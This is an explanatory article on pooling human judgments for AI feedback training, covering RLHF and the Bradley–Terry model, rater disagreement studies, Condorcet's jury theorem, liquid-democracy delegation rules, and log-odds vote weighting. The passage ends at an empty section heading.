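# Delegation chains and reputation graphs as ways to aggregate human feedback for AI

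## How human judgments of AI are collected and pooled

Delegation chains and reputation graphs are two ways of deciding how much each person's judgment should count when many people judge the same thing. In a delegation chain, a person hands their vote to someone they expect to judge better, who may pass it on again. In a reputation graph, people endorse one another, and a formula turns the endorsements into a score for each person. Delegation chains come from voting theory, and reputation graphs come from web search and computer networks. Both are relevant to AI because developers train their models partly on large numbers of human judgments, and usually give each person's judgment equal weight. Here, a rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges an AI system's output.

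### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds that when several raters have judged the same output, someone has to combine their judgments, by majority vote or some other rule, before the reward model is trained on them.

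The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set it out. If the reward model gives two answers to the same prompt the scores r₁ and r₂, then the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. This relies on the idealised assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, so if 60% of people would prefer the first answer, any given rater picks it with probability 0.6. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so it pools judgments even when nobody has chosen a rule for pooling them. Conitzer, Freedman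 and colleagues (2024) called the result "rather intransparent or flawed" in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Lambert describes RLHF as now mostly a tool for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Human raters therefore matter most on tasks without an automatic check, where their judgments are also hardest to verify.

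### How often raters disagree

Human judges often disagree, even when they are experts. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts got about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts. A majority vote decided each label, so roughly four labels in ten were decided by two votes to one.

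More time and closer expertise don't seem to eliminate disagreement between raters. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, people from the relevant occupation averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Agreement between raters looks lower on finer scales. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each item on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of items. Jha then kept only the items on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these items, a figure Jha treats as a floor because such items are probably easier to judge. The experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels still ranked the dataset's six AI models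 in exactly the same order, because the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. But Jha estimates that with ten models, a change of raters would alter the order with probability 0.86. Reward models also learn from individual items rather than averages, so they may well reproduce the disagreement, though Jha did not test this.

Some of the disagreement arises because individual people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The sample is tiny, but if people agree with themselves about as often as they agree with others, some split votes may not reflect a difference in values.

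*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that disagreement in preference data often comes from differences in perspective rather than simple noise. It also warned that a reward model which heavily favours one answer in such cases will train the language model to serve a single point of view. These results describe the reward models of 2024, not today's systems, but the distinction still matters. Random slips tend to cancel out as raters are added, whereas differences in outlook remain, and a majority vote discards the smaller group's view. A developer cannot tell from an agreement rate alone which of the two is causing the disagreement.

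Each label usually counts the same. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that common training methods treat a three-to-two vote just like a five-to-zero vote once the votes have been reduced to a winner and a loser. When the Bradley–Terry formula is fitted to all five votes, a three-to-two split implies a lead of only about 0.4 points, while a unanimous vote pushes the lead up without limit. When the votes are reduced to a single winner, the split vote also pushes the lead up without limit.

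One method estimates each rater's reliability from the labels themselves. It guesses the true preference for every comparison, measures how often each rater matches those guesses, uses the result to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training. The method works only if each comparison has a true preference, and it can rate people who sincerely hold a minority view as unreliable.

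### Three roles for a rater's judgment

Whether that is a fault depends on the role the developer wanted the rater to play. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three roles. The first is extension, in which the rater stands in for the system's designers and makes the judgments they would make if they had time. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and agreement with them below 75% counted against a prospective rater.

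In the second role, the rater supplies evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Designers who disagree with the rater therefore have a reason to reconsider their own view. Coyne assigns Anthropic's early RLHF work to this role because in 2022 its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for some wisdom of the crowd.

The third role is authority, where a judgment counts because of who gives it. The raters act as a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer whether or not they are correct by some other standard.

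Coyne's point is that the roles call for different pipelines:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Against the designers' own labels | One label per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | One label per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the share of raters behind each answer |
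| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to collect representative feedback for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, with samples matched to census data in the United Kingdom and the United States, and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good response. They linked every rating to a profile of the rater. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

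Whether delegation improves accuracy is a question about evidence, and it fits evidence about facts best. Accuracy is the probability that a rater's judgment matches the ground truth, so it requires a ground truth. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. A rater who delegates that question to a pharmacist has probably improved the result, and the improvement can be checked. Another example is whether a model should take a stance on a politically contested issue, which Coyne treats as a matter of authority. If a rater delegates that judgment, the relevant question is whether the person who casts the vote can speak for the people who delegated it.

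Delegation is hard to reconcile with Coyne's own account of raters' authority, which rests mainly on random or representative selection. A pool that starts out representative may stop being so once its members pass their votes to a few favourites. A defender of delegation would have to appeal instead to the consent of those who delegated, which political philosophers commonly accept as a basis for authority.

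In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues suggested three ways to collect feedback when an AI system will affect too many people to consult them all. Developers could draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their feedback rights to others, who may delegate in turn, as in liquid democracy. Their position paper covers social choice theory broadly and gives delegation one sentence, presenting it as a way to represent people. The paper separately argues that pooling more people's input should make feedback more accurate on questions of truth, so its case for collective feedback draws on both evidence and authority.

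### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a precise argument for pooling judgments by simple majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right does not affect the others' chances. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as voters are added, keeping the number odd to avoid ties.

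If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. Adding these shows that the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such raters the figure is about 84%, and with eleven about 92%. The theorem also implies that when each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If three raters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

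Independence is the first assumption to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not guarantee it. Raters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading source or learned the same habits of thought, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Language models used as raters raise the same concern. Suppose four in five questions are straightforward and each rater gets them right 80% of the time, while the fifth is misleading and each rater gets it right only 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 70%, but a majority vote of three raters is right 76% of the time, compared with 78.4% if each rater had an independent 70% chance of being right on every question. A very large panel approaches 80% accuracy instead of 100%, because the majority gets every misleading question wrong.

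For the same reason, agreement between raters is poor evidence of accuracy. The experts whom Lv and colleagues recruited to compare pairs of reports had an agreement rate of 71.4%. If Condorcet's conditions held and one report in each pair really were better, that rate would imply that each expert was right about 83% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. But a shared preference for longer reports could produce the same rate even if the experts couldn't tell which report was better. To distinguish accuracy from a shared preference, a developer needs at least some questions with known answers.

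### Four alternatives to an equal count

Condorcet also assumed that every voter is equally accurate, but real raters differ. Weighting votes by accuracy can then work better than counting them equally, provided someone knows which raters are more accurate. Four mechanisms try to get better results from raters without an answer key, each using different input. In delegation, each rater either votes or names another rater to vote in their place. Trust scores are calculated from raters' endorsements of one another, and an endorsement from a highly scored rater counts for more. The best-known formulas are PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, and EigenTrust, which was devised for file-sharing networks. Peer prediction uses only the raters' reports, and pays or scores each rater by comparing their reports with those of others, to give raters a reason to be careful and honest.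 The surprisingly popular method asks each rater for an answer and a prediction of how the others will respond, then selects the answer that turns out to be more common than the raters predicted. Delegation and trust scores can raise accuracy only if raters have some idea who among them judges well, which peer prediction does not require.

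## How a chain of delegations becomes a weighted vote

Voting theorists call a system of delegation chains liquid democracy. *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, 2026) traces the idea to 1884, when Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that election candidates could pass votes they had received to other candidates, though each vote could move only one step. In 1967 Gordon Tullock proposed letting citizens choose between voting directly and naming a proxy. James C. Miller added in 1969 that citizens should be able to revoke a delegation or limit it to particular issues, and Bryan Ford's *Delegative Democracy* (2002) made delegation transitive. The best-documented software is LiquidFeedback, which the German Pirate Party used for its internal debates.

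### Following the arrows

To count the votes, a program builds the delegation graph, with an arrow from each delegating rater to the rater they chose. It then follows the arrows from each rater. Each rater has at most one outgoing arrow, so there is only one route to follow. The route leads to someone who votes, to someone who neither votes nor delegates, or into a cycle. A voter's weight is the number of routes that end with them, including their own. The program adds up the weights behind each answer, and the answer with the larger total wins.

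Suppose nine raters have to decide whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine:

| Rater | Choice | Where the vote ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Votes yes | Ada |
| Ben | Delegates to Ada | Ada |
| Cleo | Delegates to Ben | Ada |
| Dan | Votes no | Dan |
| Eve | Delegates to Dan | Dan |
| Finn | Delegates to Gita | In a cycle |
| Gita | Delegates to Finn | In a cycle |
| Hugo | Neither votes nor delegates | Nowhere |
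| Iris | Delegates to Hugo | Nowhere |

Ada has a weight of 3 and Dan has a weight of 2. The other four votes reach nobody. If the program leaves those four out, the answer is yes by 3 to 2, and Ada has in effect decided the question alone.

Other rules give different results. The next table assumes that yes is the correct answer and treats the two problems separately, so the cycle column omits Hugo's and Iris's votes, and the Hugo column omits Finn's and Gita's.

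| Rule | Result for the cycle | Result for Hugo, who never votes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the votes out | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 |
| Ask for a new choice | Depends on what Finn and Gita choose | Depends on what Iris chooses |
| Count the votes as wrong | No, 4–3 | No, 4–3 |
| Toss a coin for each vote | Yes, with probability 75% | Yes, with probability 75% |
| Move to a backup delegate | Anything from yes by 5–2 to no by 4–3 | A 3–3 tie, if Iris's backup is Dan |

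### Remedies for cycles and absent delegates

Votes caught in a cycle are usually left out, both on working platforms and in theory, as Bersetche (2022) notes in *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation*. On LiquidFeedback, however, a delegation is a standing instruction that applies only when the person who gave it doesn't vote, so anyone in a cycle can break it by voting, as Grossi and Nitsche (2026) explain in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*. If Finn votes, his delegation to Gita is suspended for that question, and he receives Gita's vote along with the votes of anyone outside the cycle who had delegated to either of them. If Gita then votes too, each casts their own vote and any votes that reached them from outside the cycle. The votes are left out only if nobody in the cycle votes.

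On this view, a cycle can be a sensible precaution against forgetting to vote. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models voters who each turn up with a fixed probability and want their vote to reach someone with similar views. In one example, three voters who turn up 80%, 30% and 20% of the time delegate to one another in a ring. All three stay away with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112, so each of them has about an 89% chance that someone will cast their vote. The paper also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, every connected group of two or more voters contains exactly one cycle if the arrangement is stable, meaning that no voter could gain by switching delegates.

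This protection depends on people missing different questions. If every rater skips the same tedious items, a ring of mutual delegations doesn't help. The model also covers only similarity of views, not accuracy. Finn and Gita may have delegated to each other because each thought the other knew more about medicines. Then neither feels able to judge, and if one votes anyway, a poorly informed judgment counts twice.

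The system could instead tell Finn and Gita about the cycle and ask them to choose again. But one person's new choice can give someone else a reason to change theirs. According to *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations* (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2021), this process may have no stable end point, although some patterns of preference guarantee one. Repeated choosing also takes time, which matters if the raters have thousands of items to judge.

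Counting stray votes as wrong is useful in a proof but not in a real count, since a developer without the ground truth doesn't know which answer is wrong. A proof that delegation improves accuracy even on that assumption holds however the stray votes would have fallen. Deciding stray votes by coin toss is less pessimistic, because on a yes-or-no question each one is then right half the time. In the example, it still lowers the chance of a correct result from 100% to 75%. If the correct answer had been no, it would have raised that chance from zero to 25%.

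Cycles can't occur if people delegate only to someone more accurate than themselves, because accuracy then rises at every step in a chain. Grossi and colleagues describe a well-known model with this restriction. To enforce it, though, a developer would have to know how accurate each rater is, and could then weight the raters directly.

A program can detect a cycle as soon as the delegations are in, but Hugo's failure to vote may not be apparent until the deadline has passed. What should happen to Iris's vote also depends on whether Hugo abstained or was absent. In the system that Colley and colleagues propose, abstaining can itself be a vote, so if Hugo abstains, Iris abstains too through the delegation. If Hugo is merely absent, it makes more sense to send Iris's vote elsewhere.

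### Ranked backup delegates

Backup delegates reduce both kinds of loss. Each rater lists several delegates in order of preference, and the program uses a lower choice when a higher one doesn't lead to someone who votes. *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2023) reports earlier work by Brill and others in which one or two backups per voter saved almost all the votes that would otherwise have been lost in many simulated networks.

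But once people can list several delegates, a vote may have several possible routes, and someone has to decide which it takes. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021), in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, compared rules for doing so. Suppose Finn's backup is Dan and Gita's backup is Ada. The main rules treat them as follows:

- Breadth-first delegation takes the shortest route to a voter. Finn's vote goes straight to Dan and Gita's straight to Ada, so yes wins by 4 to 3.
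- Depth-first delegation takes the highest-ranked usable delegate at each step. Finn's vote goes through Gita to Ada, while Gita's goes through Finn to Dan. Yes again wins by 4 to 3, but each vote has ended up with the other person's backup.
- BordaBranching adds up the ranks of all the delegations in use and minimises the total. One of the two keeps their first choice and the other uses a backup, so both votes go to the same person. If that is Ada, yes wins by 5 to 2. If it is Dan, no wins by 4 to 3. The two options have the same total, so a tie-break decides the answer.

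Kotsialou and Riley (2018), in *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation*, avoid cycles by not allowing anyone to appear twice in the same chain. The depth-first and breadth-first rules both meet this condition.

To choose between rules, Brill, Delemazure and colleagues tested them against several axioms, which are properties a good rule should have. One axiom, confluence, requires that a vote passing through Gita continue along the same route as Gita's own. Otherwise Gita would have to keep track of several representatives, and holding anyone responsible would be harder. Depth-first delegation fails this test, as the example shows. It also fails guru-participation, the axiom that accepting someone's delegation should never leave a voter worse off.

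Another axiom, copy-robustness, is meant to prevent one way of gaming the system. Under breadth-first delegation, Gita's vote goes to Ada, who then has a weight of 4. Suppose Gita instead asks Ada how she is voting and casts the same vote directly. Gita is now a voter, so Finn's vote goes to Gita, Finn's first choice. Ada and Gita now have a combined weight of 5, having taken a vote from Dan without anyone changing their mind. A copy-robust rule would leave their combined weight at 4.

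Brill and colleagues proved that no rule can be both confluent and copy-robust if it chooses between routes using only the ranks along each one. BordaBranching has both properties because it uses the whole graph. Its drawback is that it breaks ties by a fixed priority order among the raters. In the example, whoever comes higher in that order keeps their first choice, so the order determines the verdict on whether the dose was right.

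Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin showed that this is unavoidable as long as each vote stays whole. No such rule can be confluent, copy-robust and anonymous (unaffected by swapping the raters' names). A rule that can split votes can satisfy generalised versions of all three. Their rule averages all the equally good results of BordaBranching, so Finn's and Gita's votes each go half to Ada and half to Dan, and yes wins by 4 to 3. The same answer comes from letting a vote move randomly through the graph, almost always to the first choice and very rarely to a backup, and working out how likely it is to stop at each person.

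Brill and colleagues also tested the rules in simulations. The figures below are averages over 1,000 artificial networks of 1,000 people each. Each person had about four contacts, and about a fifth of the people voted directly.

| Rule | Average chain length | Longest chain | Lowest-ranked choice in use | Largest share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 2% |
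| MinSum | 1.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2% |
| BordaBranching | 4.5 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Depth-first | 5.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 | 7% |

MinSum picks the route whose ranks have the lowest sum, which is a reasonable compromise between keeping chains short and following people's top choices. Short chains spread the weight more evenly, but they sometimes rely on a person's tenth choice. Following top choices produces chains of around twenty steps, and it is doubtful that the first person in such a chain has any reason to trust the last. The same pattern appeared in a network of 63,731 Facebook users. But the researchers generated the rankings themselves, because they knew of no real data on ranked delegations. People who choose delegates for their expertise might produce quite different graphs.

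### Splitting a vote or following a group

Raters could also split their votes on purpose. Iris might trust Ada and Dan equally and give each half a vote. Bersetche analysed a system that lets people divide a vote in any proportions and keep a part for themselves. Keeping even a small part prevents votes from being trapped in a cycle. If Finn and Gita each keep a tenth and pass the rest to each other, the votes go back and forth, and a tenth of whatever arrives stays each time. Each ends up with a weight of 1, as if neither had delegated. This only helps if both are willing to vote.

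Bersetche wanted a system that matches ordinary liquid democracy when nobody splits a vote. Delegating a whole vote to someone should have the same effect as copying how that person divides their own. Voters should have at least as much weight as the share of their vote they keep, and none if they give it all away. He also wanted to guarantee a stable state in which no one would gain by changing their delegations, which ordinary liquid democracy doesn't always have.

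His solution is to remove a small fraction ε of a vote each time it moves, so a chain of k steps loses 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ of it. If ε is 1%, a vote loses about 3% over three steps and about 18% over twenty. Any positive loss guarantees a stable state, and a smaller loss brings the system closer to the three properties, but a loss of zero removes the guarantee. Votes still disappear in cycles where everyone has given their whole vote away.

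The usual objection to splitting a vote is that it weakens accountability. A rater with a single representative can check that person's record and switch if it is poor. But after several rounds of splitting, people the rater has never heard of may each hold a small fraction of the vote.

Colley and colleagues developed a different way of relying on several people. A rater can ask for their vote to match the majority of a chosen group, or to follow a more complicated logical rule, with backups in case this leads to a cycle. If Iris followed the majority of Ada, Dan and Eve, her vote would be settled as soon as two of them agreed. When people can use any logical rule, finding the result that relies least on backups is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Colley and colleagues give four quicker procedures that always finish, but these can produce different results from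 the same ballots.

### Discounting long chains

In Bersetche's system, votes lose weight at each step for technical reasons, and the loss is ideally tiny. In viscous democracy, which Paolo Boldi and colleagues proposed in 2009, they lose weight on the theory that trust weakens as it passes from person to person. Each step multiplies a vote by a factor α between 0 and 1, similar to the damping factor in PageRank. With α = 0.8, Ben's vote is worth 0.8 when it reaches Ada, and Cleo's is worth 0.64. Ada's weight falls from 3 to 2.44 and Dan's from 2 to 1.8. Even an endless chain could give the person at its end a weight of no more than 1 / (1 − α), or 5.

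With a discount, people no longer count equally. Cleo could raise the value of her vote to 0.8 by delegating straight to Ada, or to 1 by voting directly and copying Ada's vote. The discount therefore gives less weight to people who need a friend to find an expert than to people who already know who the experts are.

Grossi and Nitsche argue that long chains need no discount, because their influence fades anyway when delegations are only defaults. Suppose everyone votes directly with probability p. A vote that starts d steps away from someone reaches them only if nobody before them in the chain votes directly, which has probability (1 − p)ᵈ. Someone at the end of a very long chain therefore casts about 1/p votes on average when they vote. If p is 50%, a chain of 10,000 people yields an average of two votes, while 10,000 direct delegations yield 5,001. Here 1 − p plays the same role as α, but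 a vote that doesn't reach the end is cast at full weight by someone earlier in the chain.

Grossi and Nitsche conclude that limits on passing votes along could backfire, since people would delegate directly to a few well-known figures. Their argument is much weaker when few people vote. If each person has a 1% chance of voting, the person at the end of a long chain can expect to cast 100 votes. The argument also assumes that everyone is equally likely to vote, whereas people who delegate because they know little about a subject may hardly ever vote on it. And because the expected number of votes is an average over many questions, one person could still cast all of a chain's votes on a question where nobody else in the chain votes directly.

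### Delegating topic by topic

A rater who trusts Ben on writing may prefer a pharmacist on drug doses. LiquidFeedback lets members name a default delegate for everything, another for a policy area and another for a single issue, and applies the most specific choice. Members can start with one delegate and add others when they have a reason to, so setting up takes little effort. But these layers can combine to create cycles that no single layer contains. If Ada delegates everything to Ben, and Ben delegates only medical questions to Ada, they form a cycle on medical questions but not on other topics.

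Delegating different questions to different people can also produce contradictions. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, studied this problem for logically linked questions. Suppose a rater must judge whether an answer is accurate, whether it is clear, and whether it is both. If three delegates handle the three questions, the rater's votes could be yes, yes and no, even though each delegate is consistent. A system can require each person's votes to be consistent, but it then has to override some of the delegations.

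The comparisons that developers use to train reward models can have the same problem. If a rater delegates each comparison to a different person, the rater's votes may favour answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can order the answers to match all three votes.

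## When delegation can make a group more accurate

Delegation moves votes to people who may judge better, but it also discards the judgments of the people who delegate. Condorcet's theorem implies that even mediocre judgments can be worth keeping if they are independent. Delegation therefore makes a group more accurate only if the delegates judge well enough to make up for the judgments that are lost.

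### An example with five raters

Suppose five raters decide whether a model has answered a question correctly. Four are right 60% of the time, and the fifth, an expert, is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and everyone knows who the expert is. Each of the four could make their vote more accurate by delegating it to the expert.

If all four delegate to the expert, the expert decides alone and the group is right 70.0% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 71.7% of the time. When the expert is right, the majority is right if at least two of the other four are, which has probability 0.8208. When the expert is wrong, at least three of the four must be right, which has probability 0.4752. The majority's accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.8208 + 0.3 × 0.4752.

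A single delegation works even better, making the group right 72.0% of the time. The expert then has two votes and the other three raters have one each, so the expert's answer wins if at least one of them agrees. But if a second rater delegates, the expert holds three of the five votes and again decides alone.

So exactly one of the four should delegate, but nothing in their situations determines which one. If each delegates with probability 25%, there is one delegation on average, but two or more about a quarter of the time, and the group's accuracy falls to 71.4%. Without coordination, the group is most accurate when each member delegates about 5% of the time, which beats a majority vote by less than 0.03 percentage points.

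### How many votes an expert deserves

The group can do better by keeping all five judgments and giving the expert's more weight. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the best possible weights, as does earlier work by Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If a rater with accuracy p votes yes, that vote is p / (1 − p) times as likely when yes is correct as when no is correct. This ratio is the odds that the rater is right. It is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, for the expert and 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, for each of the others. When errors are independent, the odds of raters who agree multiply. The group should therefore choose yes if the product of the odds on the yes side is larger than the product on the no side. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums,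 so the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the log-odds of their accuracy:

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The expert's weight is 0.847 and each of the others has a weight of 0.405, so the expert should get about 2.1 times as many votes as anyone else. Full delegation gives the expert five votes, which is far more than that. Two 60% raters who agree have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so together they are almost as informative as the expert.

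With these weights, the expert is outvoted only if all four other raters disagree. The group is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9744 + 0.3 × 0.1296, or 72.1%.

| Arrangement | Expert's weight relative to each other voter | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, equal weights | 1 | 71.7% |
| One rater delegates to the expert | 2 | 72.0% |
| All four delegate to the expert | No other voters | 70.0% |
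| Everyone votes, log-odds weights | 2.1 | 72.1% |

The differences are small because the expert isn't much better than the others. Full delegation would be best if the expert's odds of being right exceeded 1.5⁴, which means an accuracy above about 83.5%. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example of this kind, with three experts who are right 60% of the time, one who is right 70% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time. The best expert's log-odds are greater than everyone else's combined. Letting that expert decide alone gives 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for a majority vote.

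When a group has two outstanding judges, giving all the votes to one of them is usually a mistake. Shapley and Grofman considered a group in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best two alone. Weighting the votes by log-odds raises accuracy to 92.7%, because the best two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

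A rater's log-odds weight depends only on that rater's accuracy, so a developer could keep using the same weight when other raters join or leave. But the accuracy is hard to know, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that when accuracies have to be estimated from past performance, standard statistical theory no longer gives a single best rule.

Rough estimates may be good enough, though. Abramowitz and colleagues imagined a judge who is right only 60% of the time and who estimates each expert's accuracy by how often the two of them agree. The expert who is right 90% of the time then appears to be right only 58% of the time, but still ranks above the others. Weights based on these estimates give the group an accuracy of 89.8%, almost the best possible. The judge needs to see enough of each expert's votes to measure agreement.

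Delegation does not require such estimates, because raters choose whom to trust. However, a rater can only delegate a whole vote, and the group loses one judgment each time a rater does so.

### Why no local rule is safe

Raters who delegate usually know only a few of the other raters. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether people in this position could follow any rule that reliably does at least as well as direct voting. In their model, one of two answers is correct. The model favors delegation because voters can delegate only to acquaintances who are more accurate than they are by at least a fixed margin.

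A local mechanism is a rule that sets each voter's probability of delegating to each acquaintance based only on whom the voter knows and which of those people clear the margin. One example is delegating to a random acquaintance who clears the margin. A rule that allows delegation only to someone with fewer than ten votes isn't local, because the number of votes a person holds depends on how others in the network delegate.

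Kahng and colleagues define the gain of a mechanism as the group's probability of being right when it uses the mechanism, minus its probability of being right when everyone votes. They wanted a mechanism with two properties:

- **Positive gain.** For some fixed amount, every sufficiently large group size has at least one network in which the mechanism beats direct voting by that amount or more.
- **Do no harm.** As groups grow, the largest loss that the mechanism can cause in any network shrinks to zero.

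Positive gain is a very weak requirement that mainly rules out never delegating. Even so, they proved that no local mechanism has both properties.

Delegation can make a group less accurate even when everyone who delegates chooses a better judge. In one star-shaped network, the voter at the centre is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time and knows only the central voter. If everyone votes, a large group is almost certain to be right. If everyone else delegates to the central voter, the group is right only 80% of the time, however large it is.

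The proof also covers more careful rules, such as one that forbids delegation by people who know only one better judge. A mechanism with positive gain must delegate in some local situation, such as when a voter has ten acquaintances and three of them are better judges. Kahng and colleagues construct a large network in which many voters are in this situation and all have the same three better judges. They add unconnected voters, whose accuracy they choose so that the correct answer wins a direct vote narrowly but reliably. Once many of the connected voters have delegated, the correct answer almost always loses if the three judges are all wrong. If each judge is right 80% of the time, all three are wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The loss in accuracy is small in this case, but it doesn't shrink as the group grows.

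A central program can avoid the problem by limiting how many votes anyone receives. Kahng and colleagues' version, Greedy Cap, finds the voter to whom the most people could delegate, assigns delegations to that voter up to a cap, sets everyone involved aside and repeats. It has both properties as long as nobody's accuracy is too close to 0 or 1. The cap must rise as the group grows, but more slowly than the square root of log n, where n is the number of voters. For a million voters, that square root is below 4, so the proof covers only very low caps.

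### A stronger criticism and a reply

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, doubted that people would always delegate to better judges. A voter who is right only 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question is in effect 90% confident of the wrong answer, so someone who is right 70% of the time will look badly misinformed to them. Caragiannis and Micha therefore assumed that voters delegate to people less accurate than themselves if they are right less than half the time, and to people more accurate than themselves if they are right more than half the time.

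Under this assumption, they compared local mechanisms with two simple policies, having everyone vote and having everyone who can delegate do so. Any local mechanism does worse than the better policy in some group, by almost 50 percentage points minus the required margin between voter and delegate. That group contains one potential delegate, followers who know that person, and partisans who always vote the same way and whom the followers can't see.

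Suppose the partisans are split so that the correct answer needs every remaining vote. The followers should all delegate, because they will hardly ever all be right if they vote separately. Now suppose the correct answer needs slightly fewer votes than the followers would normally give it by voting themselves. They should all vote, because the correct answer is then almost certain to win. The followers can't tell these situations apart, so any fixed probability of delegating will do badly in one of them.

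Caragiannis and Micha also showed that delegating to a worse judge can help. In a group of 101 voters, 50 might always be wrong, 50 might be right 99% of the time, and one might be right 98% of the time. The correct answer wins only if all 51 good judges vote for it. If they vote separately, that happens about 59% of the time. If the 50 best judges all delegate to the slightly worse one, the group is right 98% of the time. Concentrating votes makes people right or wrong together, which is useful when the correct answer can't win without all of their votes.

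Caragiannis and Micha's last result is that computing the highest accuracy any set of delegations could achieve is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows the whole network and everyone's accuracy. Estimating it to within one-sixteenth is also NP-hard. They took this as a reason to doubt that voters acting separately would find good delegations.

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, replied that these results have little relevance to real delegation. They argued that people delegate mainly on trust and reputation, usually before they know the question, so they have no hunch for a delegate to confirm. A student who is likely to get a hard mathematical question wrong would still delegate to a professor. Butterworth and Booth suggested that about 90% of delegated votes would come from standing choices of this kind, though they extrapolated from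 limited data on the German Pirate Party. They also argued that the harmful networks are unlikely to arise, that limits on voting power would contain the damage, and that a group doesn't need the best possible delegations if ordinary ones lead to the right answer.

The point about trust is plausible, and a group can do well without finding the optimum. But the reply does not resolve the star network problem, because everyone in that network delegates to a better judge. Limits on voting power would help, but they require the central control that Kahng and colleagues had already found useful. Butterworth and Booth also expect people to learn whom to trust by comparing past votes with outcomes, but raters of AI outputs may never find out which answer was right.

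### Random delegation in large groups

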